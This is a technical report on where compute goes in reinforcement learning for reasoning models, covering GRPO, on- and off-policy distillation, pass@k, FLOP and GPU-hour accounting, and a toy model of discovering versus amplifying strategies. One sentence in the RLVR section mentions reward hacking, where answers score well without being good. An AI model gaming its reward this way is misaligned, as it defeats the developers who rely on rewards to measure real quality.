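# Where the compute cost of reinforcement learning for reasoning lies: discovering strategies or transferring them

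## How reinforcement learning and distillation train a model to reason

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps before it gives a final answer. Developers mainly train these models in two ways. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many problems, and training adjusts it towards the attempts that succeeded. In distillation, developers train one model, the student, to reproduce the behaviour of another, the teacher. Distillation often takes a small fraction of the computation that reinforcement learning takes, and researchers disagree about why.

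### A language model as a policy

A language model works on tokens, units of text about as long as a short word. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again, building the answer one token at a time. In reinforcement learning terms, the state is the problem plus the tokens so far, the action is the next token, and a policy is any rule that gives each action a probability in each state. The language model is therefore the policy, usually written $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for the weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts.

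The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the model will almost never write the same long solution twice. If each of 8,000 tokens had a probability of 0.99, the chance of that exact text would be about $10^{-35}$. Training can still make correct solutions more common, because one change to the weights shifts the token probabilities in many texts at once.

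Training a model to reason starts from a base model, which learned during pretraining to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Some developers briefly train the base model on worked examples before reinforcement learning. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek did this with thousands of examples for its model R1, but not for the companion model R1-Zero.

### One step of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

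In earlier reinforcement learning for chatbots, developers trained a separate reward model on people's rankings of answers, then used it to score the chatbot's answers. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a deterministic check, such as a calculator for mathematics or a compiler for code, as Raschka explains in *The State of Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek combined a reward for a correct final answer with a reward for putting the reasoning inside designated tags. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because long training with them tends to produce answers that score well without being good, known as reward hacking.

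A rollout is one complete answer, including its reasoning, sampled from the model during training. For example, a training step with 64 problems, 16 rollouts per problem and 8,000 tokens per rollout contains 64 × 16 = 1,024 rollouts and about 8.2 million tokens. Real rollouts vary in length, but a fixed length keeps the arithmetic simple. These problem and rollout counts are ordinary. *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes 64 problems with 16 rollouts each among the settings it compares, and R1-Zero trained on 32 problems with 16 rollouts each per step.

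First, the current model writes all 1,024 rollouts without seeing any solution. The checking program then compares each final answer with the known one and returns 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The 8.2 million tokens in these rollouts yield 1,024 binary rewards.

The next task is to turn those rewards into a direction for the weights. A common algorithm for this is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Its predecessor, Proximal Policy Optimization, needed a critic, a second model that estimates how much reward to expect. GRPO does without one and compares each rollout with the others for the same problem. If a group of $G$ rollouts earns rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of rollout $i$ is

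$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

If 4 of the 16 rollouts for one problem are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct rollout gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If only one rollout is right, its advantage rises to +3.87, and each of the 15 failures gets −0.26. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore gives a rare success on a hard problem a large weight, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists among the method's biases. If all 16 are wrong or all 16 are right, every reward equals the mean and the group contributes no reward signal, so Li and colleagues removed from their training data the problems that the model always or never solved.

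The last part of the step is the update. For each token $t$ of rollout $i$, let $\rho_{i,t}$ be the token's probability under the weights as they now stand, divided by its probability when the model sampled it. GRPO changes the weights to increase the average, over tokens and rollouts, of

$$\min\big(\rho_{i,t} A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_i\big)$$

Training raises a token's probability when its advantage is positive and lowers it when the advantage is negative. The clip limits how far a single batch can push that probability. With $\varepsilon$ = 0.2, a token from a successful rollout that had a probability of 0.10 at sampling gets no further push upward once it passes 0.12. The limit matters when developers take several updates from the same rollouts. DeepSeek, for example, sampled 8,192 outputs at a time and split them into 16 smaller batches, so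 the weights had already changed by the time it trained on the later batches. The original GRPO also subtracts a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model.

This form of GRPO assigns the same advantage to every token in a rollout. If a solution goes wrong at token 3,000, the update penalizes the correct algebra before that point as much as the mistake. Working out which tokens caused a success or failure is called credit assignment. GRPO handles it only statistically, by making tokens that tend to appear in successful rollouts more probable over many comparisons. After each update, the changed model generates new rollouts and the cycle repeats.

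### Supervised fine-tuning and two forms of distillation

Supervised fine-tuning needs no rollouts from the model in training. The developer supplies finished texts, and training raises the probability of each token given the tokens before it. For a problem $x$ and a text $y$ the loss is

$$-\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Training corrects the model at each position in the text. A token the model gives a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one it gives 0.01 adds 4.6, so training concentrates on tokens the model did not expect.

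Off-policy distillation is supervised fine-tuning on text that a teacher model wrote. Text is on-policy if the current student wrote it and off-policy otherwise. In the running example, the teacher would write the 1,024 solutions and the student would train on their 8.2 million tokens. Developers can reuse the dataset for many students. If they have access to the teacher's internal probabilities, they can also train the student to match the teacher's whole distribution at each position instead of only the token that appears there.

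Off-policy training can leave a student unprepared for the states it reaches when generating its own answer. Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-policy Distillation of Language Models*, point out that these partial texts can be quite unlike any in the training data, and that one early error can then lead to others. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, give the worst case from the theory of imitation learning: if the learner makes errors at a small rate $\varepsilon$ on the expert's states, the accumulated error over $T$ steps can grow in proportion to $\varepsilon T^2$, and a reasoning text has thousands of steps.

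On-policy distillation moves the teacher's guidance to the student's own text. The student writes the rollouts, exactly as in RLVR. The teacher then processes each rollout and computes what probability it would have given to every token the student chose. The usual measure of disagreement is the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) writes for each token as

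$$\text{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{teacher}}) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\log \pi_\theta(x_{t+1} \mid x_{1..t}) - \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(x_{t+1} \mid x_{1..t})\big]$$

The $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over text that the student samples. In practice, most implementations use only the token the student wrote, as *Breaking the Tokenizer Barrier* (2026) notes, and set that token's advantage to the teacher's log-probability minus the student's. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the advantage is log(0.05/0.5) = −2.3, and training makes the token less likely. A token with 0.2 from the student and 0.6 from the teacher has an advantage of +1.1. Where the two agree, the advantage is zero. The rest of the reinforcement learning setup can stay the same, and the method needs no answer key.

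Reverse KL differs from forward KL in which model's distribution it averages over. Forward KL averages over the teacher's distribution, so it penalises the student for giving low probability to tokens that are likely under the teacher. Reverse KL averages over the student's distribution and penalises it for putting probability on tokens that are unlikely under the teacher. A student trained with reverse KL tends to concentrate on one of the teacher's likely continuations instead of spreading its probability over all of them.

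In self-distillation, the teacher and student are the same model, but only the teacher's input includes extra information, such as the solution to the problem.

| Method | Who writes the text | Where feedback comes from | How often it arrives | Feedback in the running example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | People or another model | The supplied text | Every token | 8.2 million target tokens |
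| Off-policy distillation | The teacher | The teacher's text or probabilities | Every token | 8.2 million target tokens |
| On-policy distillation | The student | The teacher's probabilities | Every token | 8.2 million scores |
| RLVR | The model in training | A checking program | Once per rollout | 1,024 rewards |

### Measuring success with pass@1 and pass@k

Pass@1 is the chance that a single sampled answer is correct. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, estimate it by drawing $n$ answers to a problem, counting the $c$ correct ones and computing

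$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the chance that $k$ answers picked from the $n$ are all wrong. For the problem above, with 4 correct answers out of 16, pass@1 is 25%, pass@4 is 73% and pass@8 is 96%. Putting the measured 25% into the simpler expression $1-(1-p)^k$ would give 68% for pass@4, but Chen and colleagues show that this expression is biased when $p$ is estimated from a sample. A benchmark's score is the average of pass@k over its problems.

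Pass@1 and pass@k can differ widely for the same model. A model with a true success rate of 1% on a problem will nearly always fail on a single try, but it has a 15% chance of at least one success in 16 tries and a 63% chance in 100. Pass@1 therefore measures reliability, while pass@k at a large k measures whether the model ever produces a correct answer. Chen and colleagues found that more random sampling works better when k is large, since it makes the answers more varied.

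### Measuring cost in FLOPs and GPU hours

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as an addition or multiplication. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) gives the usual estimate of the compute needed to run and train a model with $N$ weights. Running the model forward over one token takes about $2N$ FLOPs, one multiplication and one addition per weight. Working out how to change the weights takes about another $4N$, so training on a token takes roughly $6N$. For a model with 8 billion weights, sampling the 8.2 million tokens of the running example takes about $1.3 \times 10^{17}$ FLOPs, and one training pass over them takes about $3.9 \times 10^{17}$.

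These estimates leave out attention, the mechanism that lets each token use information from earlier ones. Attention takes more compute per token as the text gets longer. *CWM* (2025), a report on an open model for code, says it adds $6SdL$ per token during training, where $S$ is the number of tokens in the text, $d$ is the model's hidden dimension and $L$ is its number of layers. With 8,000 tokens, 36 layers and a hidden dimension of 4,096, attention adds about 15% to the $6N$.

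GPU hours are the number of GPUs multiplied by the hours they run, so 100 GPUs running for three hours use 300 GPU hours, whether they are calculating or waiting. How much they wait depends heavily on the kind of work. When a model generates text, each token depends on the one before, so the GPU has to read the weights from memory again for every new token. Li and colleagues explain that memory speed, rather than arithmetic speed, often limits generation when few rollouts are in progress. Generating many rollouts at once produces more tokens each time the GPU reads the weights. When the text already exists, as in a training pass, the GPU can process all its positions in parallel, which keeps its arithmetic units far busier.

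The same number of FLOPs can therefore take very different amounts of time. In the figures above, sampling accounts for a quarter of the arithmetic but can take a much larger share of the GPU hours. In on-policy distillation, the teacher takes a smaller share of the time than of the FLOPs. A teacher with 32 billion weights needs about $5.2 \times 10^{17}$ FLOPs to score the 8.2 million tokens, as much as the student's sampling and training pass together. But the teacher only scores finished text, so the work parallelises well, and Thinking Machines Lab cautions that FLOP counts overstate its practical cost. A claim that one method needs ten times less compute than another should therefore specify whether it compares FLOPs or GPU hours.

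### The question

Suppose a developer trains a base model with RLVR until it solves hard problems well, then uses it as the teacher for a fresh copy of the same base model. Both runs start from the same weights and train toward the same behaviour. If distillation needs only a small fraction of the computation, the need to change the weights cannot by itself explain why the original run used so much. The distilled copy had both a teacher that already showed the finished behaviour and feedback on every token, and this comparison alone does not show which advantage reduced the computation.

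Thinking Machines Lab argues that most of the compute in reinforcement learning goes to discovery, which means sampling until the model produces a rewarded strategy that it rarely or never uses on that kind of problem. On this view, distillation takes little compute because the teacher's strategy no longer has to be found. The rival view is that useful strategies are in the base model from the start or turn up early, and that most of the compute goes to amplification, which means raising their probability until the model uses them reliably. Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026) take a strong version of this view in *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, arguing that reinforcement learning only shifts probability among solutions the base model already contains. Distillation would then take little compute because a teacher's scores show where to move the probability at each token, while RLVR provides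 only one reward per rollout from which to infer this.

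## What counts as discovering, amplifying and transferring a strategy

Testing the two competing explanations of where a run's compute goes requires a rule for assigning each rollout's compute to discovery or amplification, and that rule depends on what counts as a strategy. Altabaa and Lafferty (2026), in *Uncovering Latent Reasoning Strategies in Language Models*, describe a strategy as the broad procedure behind a solution, such as proof by induction or by contradiction, and exclude wording and formatting. They split a model's behaviour into a router, which gives each strategy a probability for a given problem, and a generator, which writes an answer using a strategy sampled from those probabilities. A strategy label must also refer to the same procedure from one problem to the next.

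With this split, the chance that one rollout on problem $x$ is correct is

$$p(x) = \sum_s \pi(s \mid x)\, c(s, x)$$

where $\pi(s \mid x)$ is the probability that the model uses strategy $s$ and $c(s,x)$ is the chance of a right answer when it does. Chen, Li and Zou (2025), in *On the Mechanism of Reasoning Pattern Selection in Reinforcement Learning*, build their theory of RLVR on the same two stages.

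### The three definitions

Discovery ends with the first rewarded rollout that uses the strategy. Its compute covers every rollout up to and including that one, on average $1/(\pi c)$ rollouts. Only a strategy that the model rarely or never uses needs discovering, and the threshold for "rarely" should depend on the training budget. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) similarly defines "effective full-solution support" by whether complete successful solutions turn up often enough to find with a feasible number of samples.

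Amplification starts after the first success and lasts until the model uses the strategy reliably. Its compute goes into the rollouts and updates in between. A rise in $\pi$ and a rise in $c$ both count as amplification, because in both cases training makes something the model has already sampled more probable. *Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) treats the two as separate mechanisms, strategy selection and strategy improvement. It also uses "strategy amplification" more narrowly, for a pattern that becomes more frequent overall, and explains this as a by-product of selection.

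In transfer, a student model learns a strategy from a teacher model that already has it, by training on either complete texts the teacher wrote or the teacher's scores on the student's tokens. The teacher can be a later checkpoint of the student. The compute for transfer includes generating the teacher's texts or scores and training the student, but not training the teacher.

In one post, Thinking Machines Lab uses a broader word, "search", for rolling out a policy and assigning credit, including in rollouts generated long after the first success. A run could therefore spend most of its compute on search in this sense even if every useful strategy turned up in the first few steps. According to the same post, reinforcement learning needs a base model with some initial success, so the model has already found the outcome and training refines the strategy behind it.

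### Four hard cases

Suppose a base model uses a winning strategy once in 100,000 samples. A pass@k test with enough samples will detect it. Qu classes this as amplification, along with a solution that appears once in five attempts, but grants that the two pose very different exploration problems. Under the definitions above, only the rarer one needs to be discovered. The compute this takes depends on how many problems the strategy works on. If it works on every problem in the training set, it will appear about once every 98 steps in a run with 1,024 rollouts per step. If it works on a single problem that gets 16 rollouts per visit, it will appear about once every 6,250 visits. So a strategy can be present in the base model and still take a lot of compute to discover. Knowing that it is present does little to help estimate that compute unless someone also measures how often it appears.

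A model may use a strategy on easy problems but fail on hard ones, either because it never tries the strategy on them or because it makes mistakes in applying it. Only the first case calls for discovery. Krishnamurthy and colleagues built a setting that separates the two cases, using arithmetic modulo 11 with the numbers replaced by arbitrary symbols. Some problems ask for the result of a series of operations, and others give the result and ask for the unknown input. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, on worked solutions of two to five steps, then ran GRPO on problems of six to nine steps.

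One version had learned only to work backwards from the result. On the longer unknown-input problems, which suit that method, its accuracy rose from 38.9% before reinforcement learning to 96.0% after. This is amplification, because it got better at a method it already used. On the longer problems that ask for a result, its accuracy stayed near 12%, and it did not discover the forward method. Another version, which had learned both methods and at first chose between them at random, improved from 47.0% to 95.7%. It learned to match each problem type with the right method in about 40 steps, and its accuracy kept rising well after that, in runs of 500 to 1,000 steps. In this one synthetic task, more of the training went into carrying out a known method reliably than into learning which method to use.

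A third difficulty arises when a solution puts familiar steps in a new order. The combination earns the reward, so under the definitions above the model must discover it even if it has mastered each step. Qu tested this with two operations on five-digit strings: rotating the string and adding three to its first digit. Three small models learned both operations almost perfectly but never saw them mixed. On 150 mixed problems, with 64 samples each, none of the models produced a correct solution. After 150 GRPO updates, two of them still produced none.

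The third model, Gemma-3-1B, reached an average pass@1 of 47.6%. According to its logs, it had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 samples each before reinforcement learning, and these few successes in 128,000 attempts were enough to get training started. Showing the models mixed examples before reinforcement learning also worked. After 100 such examples, Qwen3-1.7B started at 6.4%, and GRPO raised it to 45.2%.

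Krishnamurthy and colleagues similarly found that their model learned to chain three to five sub-problems only if its fine-tuning data had included chains of two. They acknowledge a tension with Yuan and colleagues (2025), who used reinforcement learning to teach a model to compose skills it already had. Qu's result suggests one way to reconcile the two findings, since setups that look alike can differ in whether the starting model ever samples a full composition.

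The last case is a right answer reached by wrong reasoning. A checker that tests only the answer will reward it, but it does not count as discovering the sound method, because the rollout did not use that method. Suppose 1 rollout in 1,000 reasons soundly and has a 90% chance of getting the answer right, while the other 999 each have a 10% chance of guessing it. About 101 of the 1,000 will earn reward, and on average fewer than one of those will have reasoned soundly. Dating discovery by the first reward would therefore almost certainly put it too early.

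GRPO can still make correct reasoning more likely. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) shows that it does so on average if correct reasoning leads to right answers more often than incorrect reasoning does. The example meets that condition, since correct reasoning leads to the right answer 90% of the time and incorrect reasoning 10%. But the condition concerns only the direction of the update, not how long training must run before it produces a sound rollout. Qu avoided the problem with a checker that verified every intermediate string as well as the final one.

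### Actual cost and avoidable cost

In principle, an analyst can use training logs to measure how much of a run's compute went to discovery and how much to amplification. For each problem, the analyst finds the first rewarded rollout that uses the strategy, counts the compute up to and including that rollout as discovery, and counts the rest as amplification. This has to be done separately for each problem, because in a single step a run may be searching for the strategy on one problem and reinforcing it on another. It also requires a reliable way to label strategies, because with very broad labels almost every strategy will look present from the start.

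The second question is how much compute the developer would have saved by supplying the strategy in advance. Measuring this takes another run, because the original run's logs are not enough, and the result depends on what the developer supplies. A single worked solution may save only the compute used before the first success. Brief fine-tuning that makes the strategy ten times more common also saves the slowest part of amplification. A teacher that provides solutions or scores throughout may remove nearly all the compute needed for discovery and amplification. The saving can therefore be far larger than the compute the original run used for discovery.

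### A model with two strategies

The following example is this report's own, with numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. A model faces one problem and picks strategy A with probability $p$ or strategy B with probability $1-p$. Strategy A always earns reward and B never does. The initial value of $p$ is $p_0 = 0.001$.

Discovery takes 1,000 rollouts on average, or about one step of 1,024, but the chance that such a step contains no success is $0.999^{1024}$, or 36%.

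For amplification, let training adjust a single number $z$, with $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. A small change in $z$ changes $p$ by $p(1-p)$ times as much. Exact policy gradient moves $z$ in proportion to the slope of the expected reward, with no sampling noise. The expected reward here is simply $p$, so $z$ moves at rate $p(1-p)$ and

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = p^2(1-p)^2$$

Time is in units of one over the learning rate, so at a learning rate of 0.1 each unit takes ten steps. Integrating $1/\big(p^2(1-p)^2\big)$ from $p_0$ to one half gives

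$$T = \frac{1}{p_0} - \frac{1}{1-p_0} + 2\ln\frac{1-p_0}{p_0}$$

For $p_0 = 0.001$ this is 1,000 − 1 + 13.8, or about 1,013 units. About half of that time is spent raising A from 0.1% to 0.2%, and 905 units pass before A reaches 1%. Progress is slow at first because the model learns about A only from rollouts that use it, and those are rare.

Now suppose someone hands over a correct solution that uses A, and training maximises its log-likelihood, as in supervised fine-tuning. The objective is $\log p$, whose slope in $z$ is $1-p$, so

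$$\frac{dp}{dt} = p(1-p)^2, \qquad T = \ln\frac{1-p_0}{p_0} + 2 - \frac{1}{1-p_0}$$

and A reaches one half in about 8 units. The difference comes from one factor. As Tajwar and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, point out, the gradient of $\log p$ is the gradient of $p$ multiplied by $1/p$, which at the start is 1,000.

GRPO recovers only a little of that factor. While $p$ is far below 1/16, a fraction of about $16p$ of the groups of 16 contain a success, and almost all of those contain exactly one. That success has an advantage of 3.87 and a weight of 1/16 in the group's average, so the average push on $z$ is $16p \times 3.87/16 = 3.87p$, compared with $p$ for exact policy gradient. GRPO is therefore about four times faster at the start, and A reaches one half in about 270 units.

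Larger groups would help. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) finds that GRPO comes close to maximising $\arcsin(\sqrt{p})$, which gives rare successes more weight than $p$ does but less than $\log p$ does. With unlimited group size, that objective would take A to one half in about 63 units. A group of 16 cannot achieve this, because one success in 16 produces the same advantage whether the true rate is one in a hundred or one in ten million.

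The same limit affects methods that are designed to maximize log-likelihood directly but have to sample their own correct solutions. *SERA* (2026) shows that with $N$ rollouts per problem, the practical version of Tajwar and colleagues' method yields on average only a fraction $1-(1-p)^{N-1}$ of the log-likelihood gradient. With 16 rollouts and $p = 0.001$, that fraction is 1.5%. The figure of 8 units assumes that a correct solution is available at every update.

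If A starts at one in ten million, the numbers become:

| | $p_0$ = 0.001 | $p_0$ = 0.0000001 |
|---|---|---|
| Rollouts to the first success, on average | 1,000 | 10 million |
| Steps of 1,024 rollouts with no success | 36% | 99.99% |
| Time to one half, exact policy gradient | 1,013 | 10 million |
| Time to one half, GRPO in groups of 16 | about 270 | about 2.6 million |
| Time to one half, training on A's solutions | 8 | 17 |

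*Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024) provides theoretical support for the slow start. It studies the same kind of learner choosing among several actions, and proves that policy gradient eventually settles on the best action, but that in some problems it stays on a plateau for a time inversely proportional to that action's starting probability.

Tajwar and colleagues saw a similar contrast in image classification on ImageNet, where a random guess among 1,000 classes has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right. When starting success rates were low, standard policy gradient made little progress even with very many samples per image. Training on the correct labels made steady progress, and their own method nearly matched it when given enough samples. Their method learns from the same kind of sparse successes as standard policy gradient but weights them differently. So a large part of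 the compute needed in that experiment was due to how training used its successes, in addition to how rare they were.

### What the model implies about cheap distillation

At a learning rate of 1, the run with $p_0 = 0.001$ takes about one step to discover the strategy and 1,013 to amplify it. Supplying one success and then continuing with policy gradient would therefore have saved about one step. Training on A's solutions from the start takes about 8 steps, a reduction of more than 99%. Inferring from this reduction alone that discovery took 99% of the original run would overstate its share by a factor of about 1,000.

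The split between discovery and amplification depends on the learning rate, and setting it to 1 is an arbitrary choice. One success among 1,024 rollouts raises $z$ by the learning rate divided by 1,024. If the learning rate were 1,024, each success would raise $z$ by a full unit, and amplification would take roughly as many rollouts as discovery, although the smooth equations are only approximate for jumps that large. The ratio of amplification to discovery is about the number of rollouts per step divided by the learning rate. This ratio doesn't depend on the starting probability $p_0$, because under policy gradient the rollouts needed for both grow as $1/p_0$.

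Off-policy distillation avoids both discovery and amplification, since the teacher's texts contain A from the first update. We therefore can't infer from its low compute use which of the two took most of the compute in the original run.

On-policy distillation avoids them less completely. The student writes the text, so if it rarely picks A, the teacher rarely has an A to score. If the teacher picks A 99.9% of the time, minimising reverse KL multiplies the policy-gradient rate by the gap between the teacher's $z$ and the student's. For a student that starts by picking A one time in a thousand, that gap is initially 13.8, and A reaches one half in about 80 units. From one in ten million it takes about 455,000 units, so the time still grows almost as fast as $1/p_0$. Thinking Machines Lab notes the same limitation, that reverse-KL methods work within what the student can already produce, while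 supervised fine-tuning can add to it. Fast on-policy distillation is therefore some evidence that the student already gave the teacher's choices a reasonable probability.

### What the model leaves out

The simplified model has a single problem and a single adjustable number. Real training covers thousands of problems with one set of weights, so success on an easy problem can make the same strategy more likely on a hard one before the model being trained has solved it. In Krishnamurthy and colleagues' experiment, the version with both methods trained only on problems of two to five steps, yet its accuracy on the longer problems that ask for a result rose from 64.3% to 91.5%. Sharing weights can also hurt performance, as when training on the same short problems lowered the backward-only version's accuracy on the longer unknown-input problems from 38.9% to 25.6%.

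The learning rate is also simpler than in practice. Common optimisers such as Adam rescale each update by the recent size of the gradients, so a gradient 1,000 times smaller need not make progress 1,000 times slower. This could shorten amplification considerably without changing the wait for the first success.

Finally, B never earns reward, whereas real models have many strategies that work some of the time. Chen, Li and Zou analyse this case, holding each strategy's success rate fixed. If the starting model's overall accuracy is higher than the success rate of every strategy except the best, training moves steadily towards the best one. If a second-best strategy succeeds more often than the model's current average, training reinforces it too, which can slow the shift to the best one. Their bound on this delay grows extremely fast as the best strategy's starting share shrinks. They also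 show that supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning can shorten the delay by raising that share.

*On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) gives an example with three actions. When the best action starts at 5% and the runner-up at 1%, policy gradient gets close to the best policy within 100 iterations. When the best action starts at 1% and the runner-up at 5%, the best action first becomes less likely, and training needs more than 7,000 iterations to move away from the runner-up. The example uses exact gradients, which take every action into account from the first iteration, so none of the delay comes from waiting for a first success.

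## How a training run divides its hardware time between sampling and updating

Developers rarely log which strategy each rollout used, but many measure how much hardware time goes to generating rollouts and how much to updating the weights. The published timings vary widely, mostly because of differences in hardware and rollout length, so they are an unreliable measure of how much compute goes to discovering strategies and how much to learning them.

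### The arithmetic of one step

In the running example, the model has 8 billion weights, and each step takes about 1.3 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs for sampling and 3.9 × 10¹⁷ for updating, so updating accounts for about 75% of the total. Sampling takes $2N$ FLOPs per generated token and updating takes $6N$ per trained token, where $N$ is the number of weights. The number of weights and the number of tokens cancel out of the ratio, so the share is 75% for any model size and rollout length, provided the run trains exactly once on every token it generates.

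Real runs often don't meet that condition. If a run trains on each generated token $u$ times on average, the update share is $6u/(2+6u)$. Training on the same rollouts twice raises it to 86%. Skipping half of the rollouts, perhaps because their groups carry no reward signal, lowers it to 60%. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes dropping such groups and sampling more until the batch is full.

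Many runs pass the finished rollouts through the model again to compute the token probabilities that GRPO needs, which takes another $2N$ FLOPs per token. Running a reference model for the drift penalty adds another $2N$. With both passes, updating accounts for half of the compute, or $6N$ of the $12N$ FLOPs per token.

### Why sampling takes more time than its FLOPs suggest

Suppose a GPU can read 3 terabytes per second from its memory and perform 900 trillion FLOPs per second, roughly the figures for Nvidia's H100. At two bytes per weight, the 8 billion weights take up 16 gigabytes, so reading them once takes at least 5.3 milliseconds. If the GPU generates one rollout at a time, each read produces one token, and the arithmetic for that token takes about 0.02 milliseconds. The arithmetic units are therefore idle more than 99% of the time. Generating 300 rollouts at once produces 300 tokens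 per read, which makes the arithmetic take about as long as the read. A training pass avoids this idle time by processing the tokens of finished text in parallel.

Generating more rollouts at once helps only up to a point. For each rollout, the GPU stores intermediate results for all earlier tokens, called the key-value cache, and reads them back for every new token. The cache grows with the length of the rollout, so long rollouts slow down generation and fewer fit in memory. *SortedRL* (2026) identifies repeated reads of weights and caches as the main limit on generation speed.

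Uneven rollout lengths add to the delay. In a synchronous run, the update can't start until the last rollout in the batch finishes. *EfficientRollout* (2026) gives timings for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Half the rollouts finished within 13 seconds and 99% within 30, but the whole batch took 88. The hardware spent about two thirds of that time finishing the last 1% of rollouts, during which each read of the weights produced only a few tokens.

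Asynchronous systems reduce this waste. *INTELLECT-3* (2025) describes one in which the generator starts a new rollout whenever one finishes and loads updated weights while other rollouts are still in progress. As a result, parts of a rollout can come from older weights than the ones in training, and too much of this harms learning.

### Measured shares of time and energy

Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, collect earlier measurements of synchronous training in which sampling took roughly 70%, 85% and, for long outputs, over 90% of each step. In their own measurements, on shorter production-style answers, sampling took 49% of each step, and 58% for a variant with longer reasoning.

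*CantoneseLLM v2* (Cheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) shows more clearly how much length matters because it compares the same two models in a short and a long setting. Both are Qwen3 models trained to reason in Cantonese, one with 8 billion weights and one with 30 billion, of which about 3 billion are active for any given token. Their first GRPO stage used school arithmetic and allowed sequences of up to 4,096 tokens. Generation took 37% of the time for the smaller model and 23% for the larger one. For the larger model, updates took 41% and computing token probabilities took 28%. Checking the answers took about 11 seconds in total over 150 steps.

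The second stage covered six kinds of task and raised the limit to 16,384 tokens. Generation now took 373 of the 462 seconds (81%) in the smaller model's median step and 770 of 889 seconds (87%) in the larger model's. The larger model's rollouts averaged about 3,700 tokens, but most of the waiting was for a few that ran to the limit. The team also changed the number of GPUs and, for the smaller model, the numerical precision, so rollout length is probably the main cause of the shift but not the only one.

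Olmo 3's developers used separate GPUs for generation and training. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports what each set of GPUs consumed in the final RLVR runs of the reasoning models. The energy figures are estimates, scaled up from measured GPU power to include the data centre's other equipment and cooling.

| Run | Task | GPU hours | Energy (kWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
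| Olmo 3 7B Think | Updating | 4,880 | 2,220 |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | Generation | 4,880 | 6,114 |
| Olmo 3 32B Think | Updating | 27,400 | 12,148 |
| Olmo 3 32B Think | Generation | 68,500 | 85,817 |

Generation accounts for half of the GPU hours and 73% of the energy in the 7B run, and for 71% of the GPU hours and 88% of the energy in the 32B run. The shares differ because the GPUs for generation and training were both reserved for the whole run, and waiting GPUs add as many GPU hours as busy ones but use less energy. The split in GPU hours therefore mostly reflects how many machines the developers assigned to each task. *Olmo 3* reports that the 32B run used 20 machines for generation and 8 for training.

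The training GPUs spent about 75% of the time waiting for rollouts and drew 130 to 220 watts each, compared with about 600 watts for each GPU generating rollouts. Excluding that waiting time, generation took about 91% of the GPU time in the 32B run.

In the same run, generation took ten times as many working GPU hours as updating but only an estimated third as many FLOPs. The trainer processed about 18.7 billion tokens, which comes to 3.6 × 10²¹ FLOPs at $6N$ per token, while generating those tokens once would take 1.2 × 10²¹. On these estimates, a training GPU performed about 30 times as many FLOPs per working hour as a generation GPU. The true ratio is somewhat lower, because the generators also produced rollouts that the trainer discarded.

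Larger models show a similar imbalance. The industry newsletter article *RL Systems Mind the Gap* (Chen, Cheang and Patel, 2026) reports tests of Qwen3-235B and GLM-5 on coding tasks in which the training GPUs waited between 30% and 74% of the time. In one run, the system discarded 60% of the rollouts it started because it launched more than it needed and stopped the slow ones once the batch was full. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists up to 8,576 GPUs for inference and 1,920 for training across twelve production jobs.

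### Dividing a fixed budget between search, learning and reward

The measurements above describe how runs divided their hardware, which need not be the best division. Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, tried to find the best one for a fixed number of FLOPs. They split the total into

$$C_{\text{total}} = C_{\text{search}} + C_{\text{learning}} + C_{\text{reward}}$$

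where search means all rollout generation, learning means the weight updates, and reward means running any model that scores the rollouts. The update share is $C_{\text{learning}}/C_{\text{total}}$.

The experiments used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion weights on mathematics problems, with two rollouts per problem and at most 2,048 tokens per rollout. They also used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. Within each budget, the experiments varied the size of these matrices and the number of training steps. For the 3-billion-weight model, they also compared several kinds of reward. The update share in the best runs was near 0.72 with rule-based rewards and about 0.44 with a process reward model, a second model that scores the intermediate steps of a solution.

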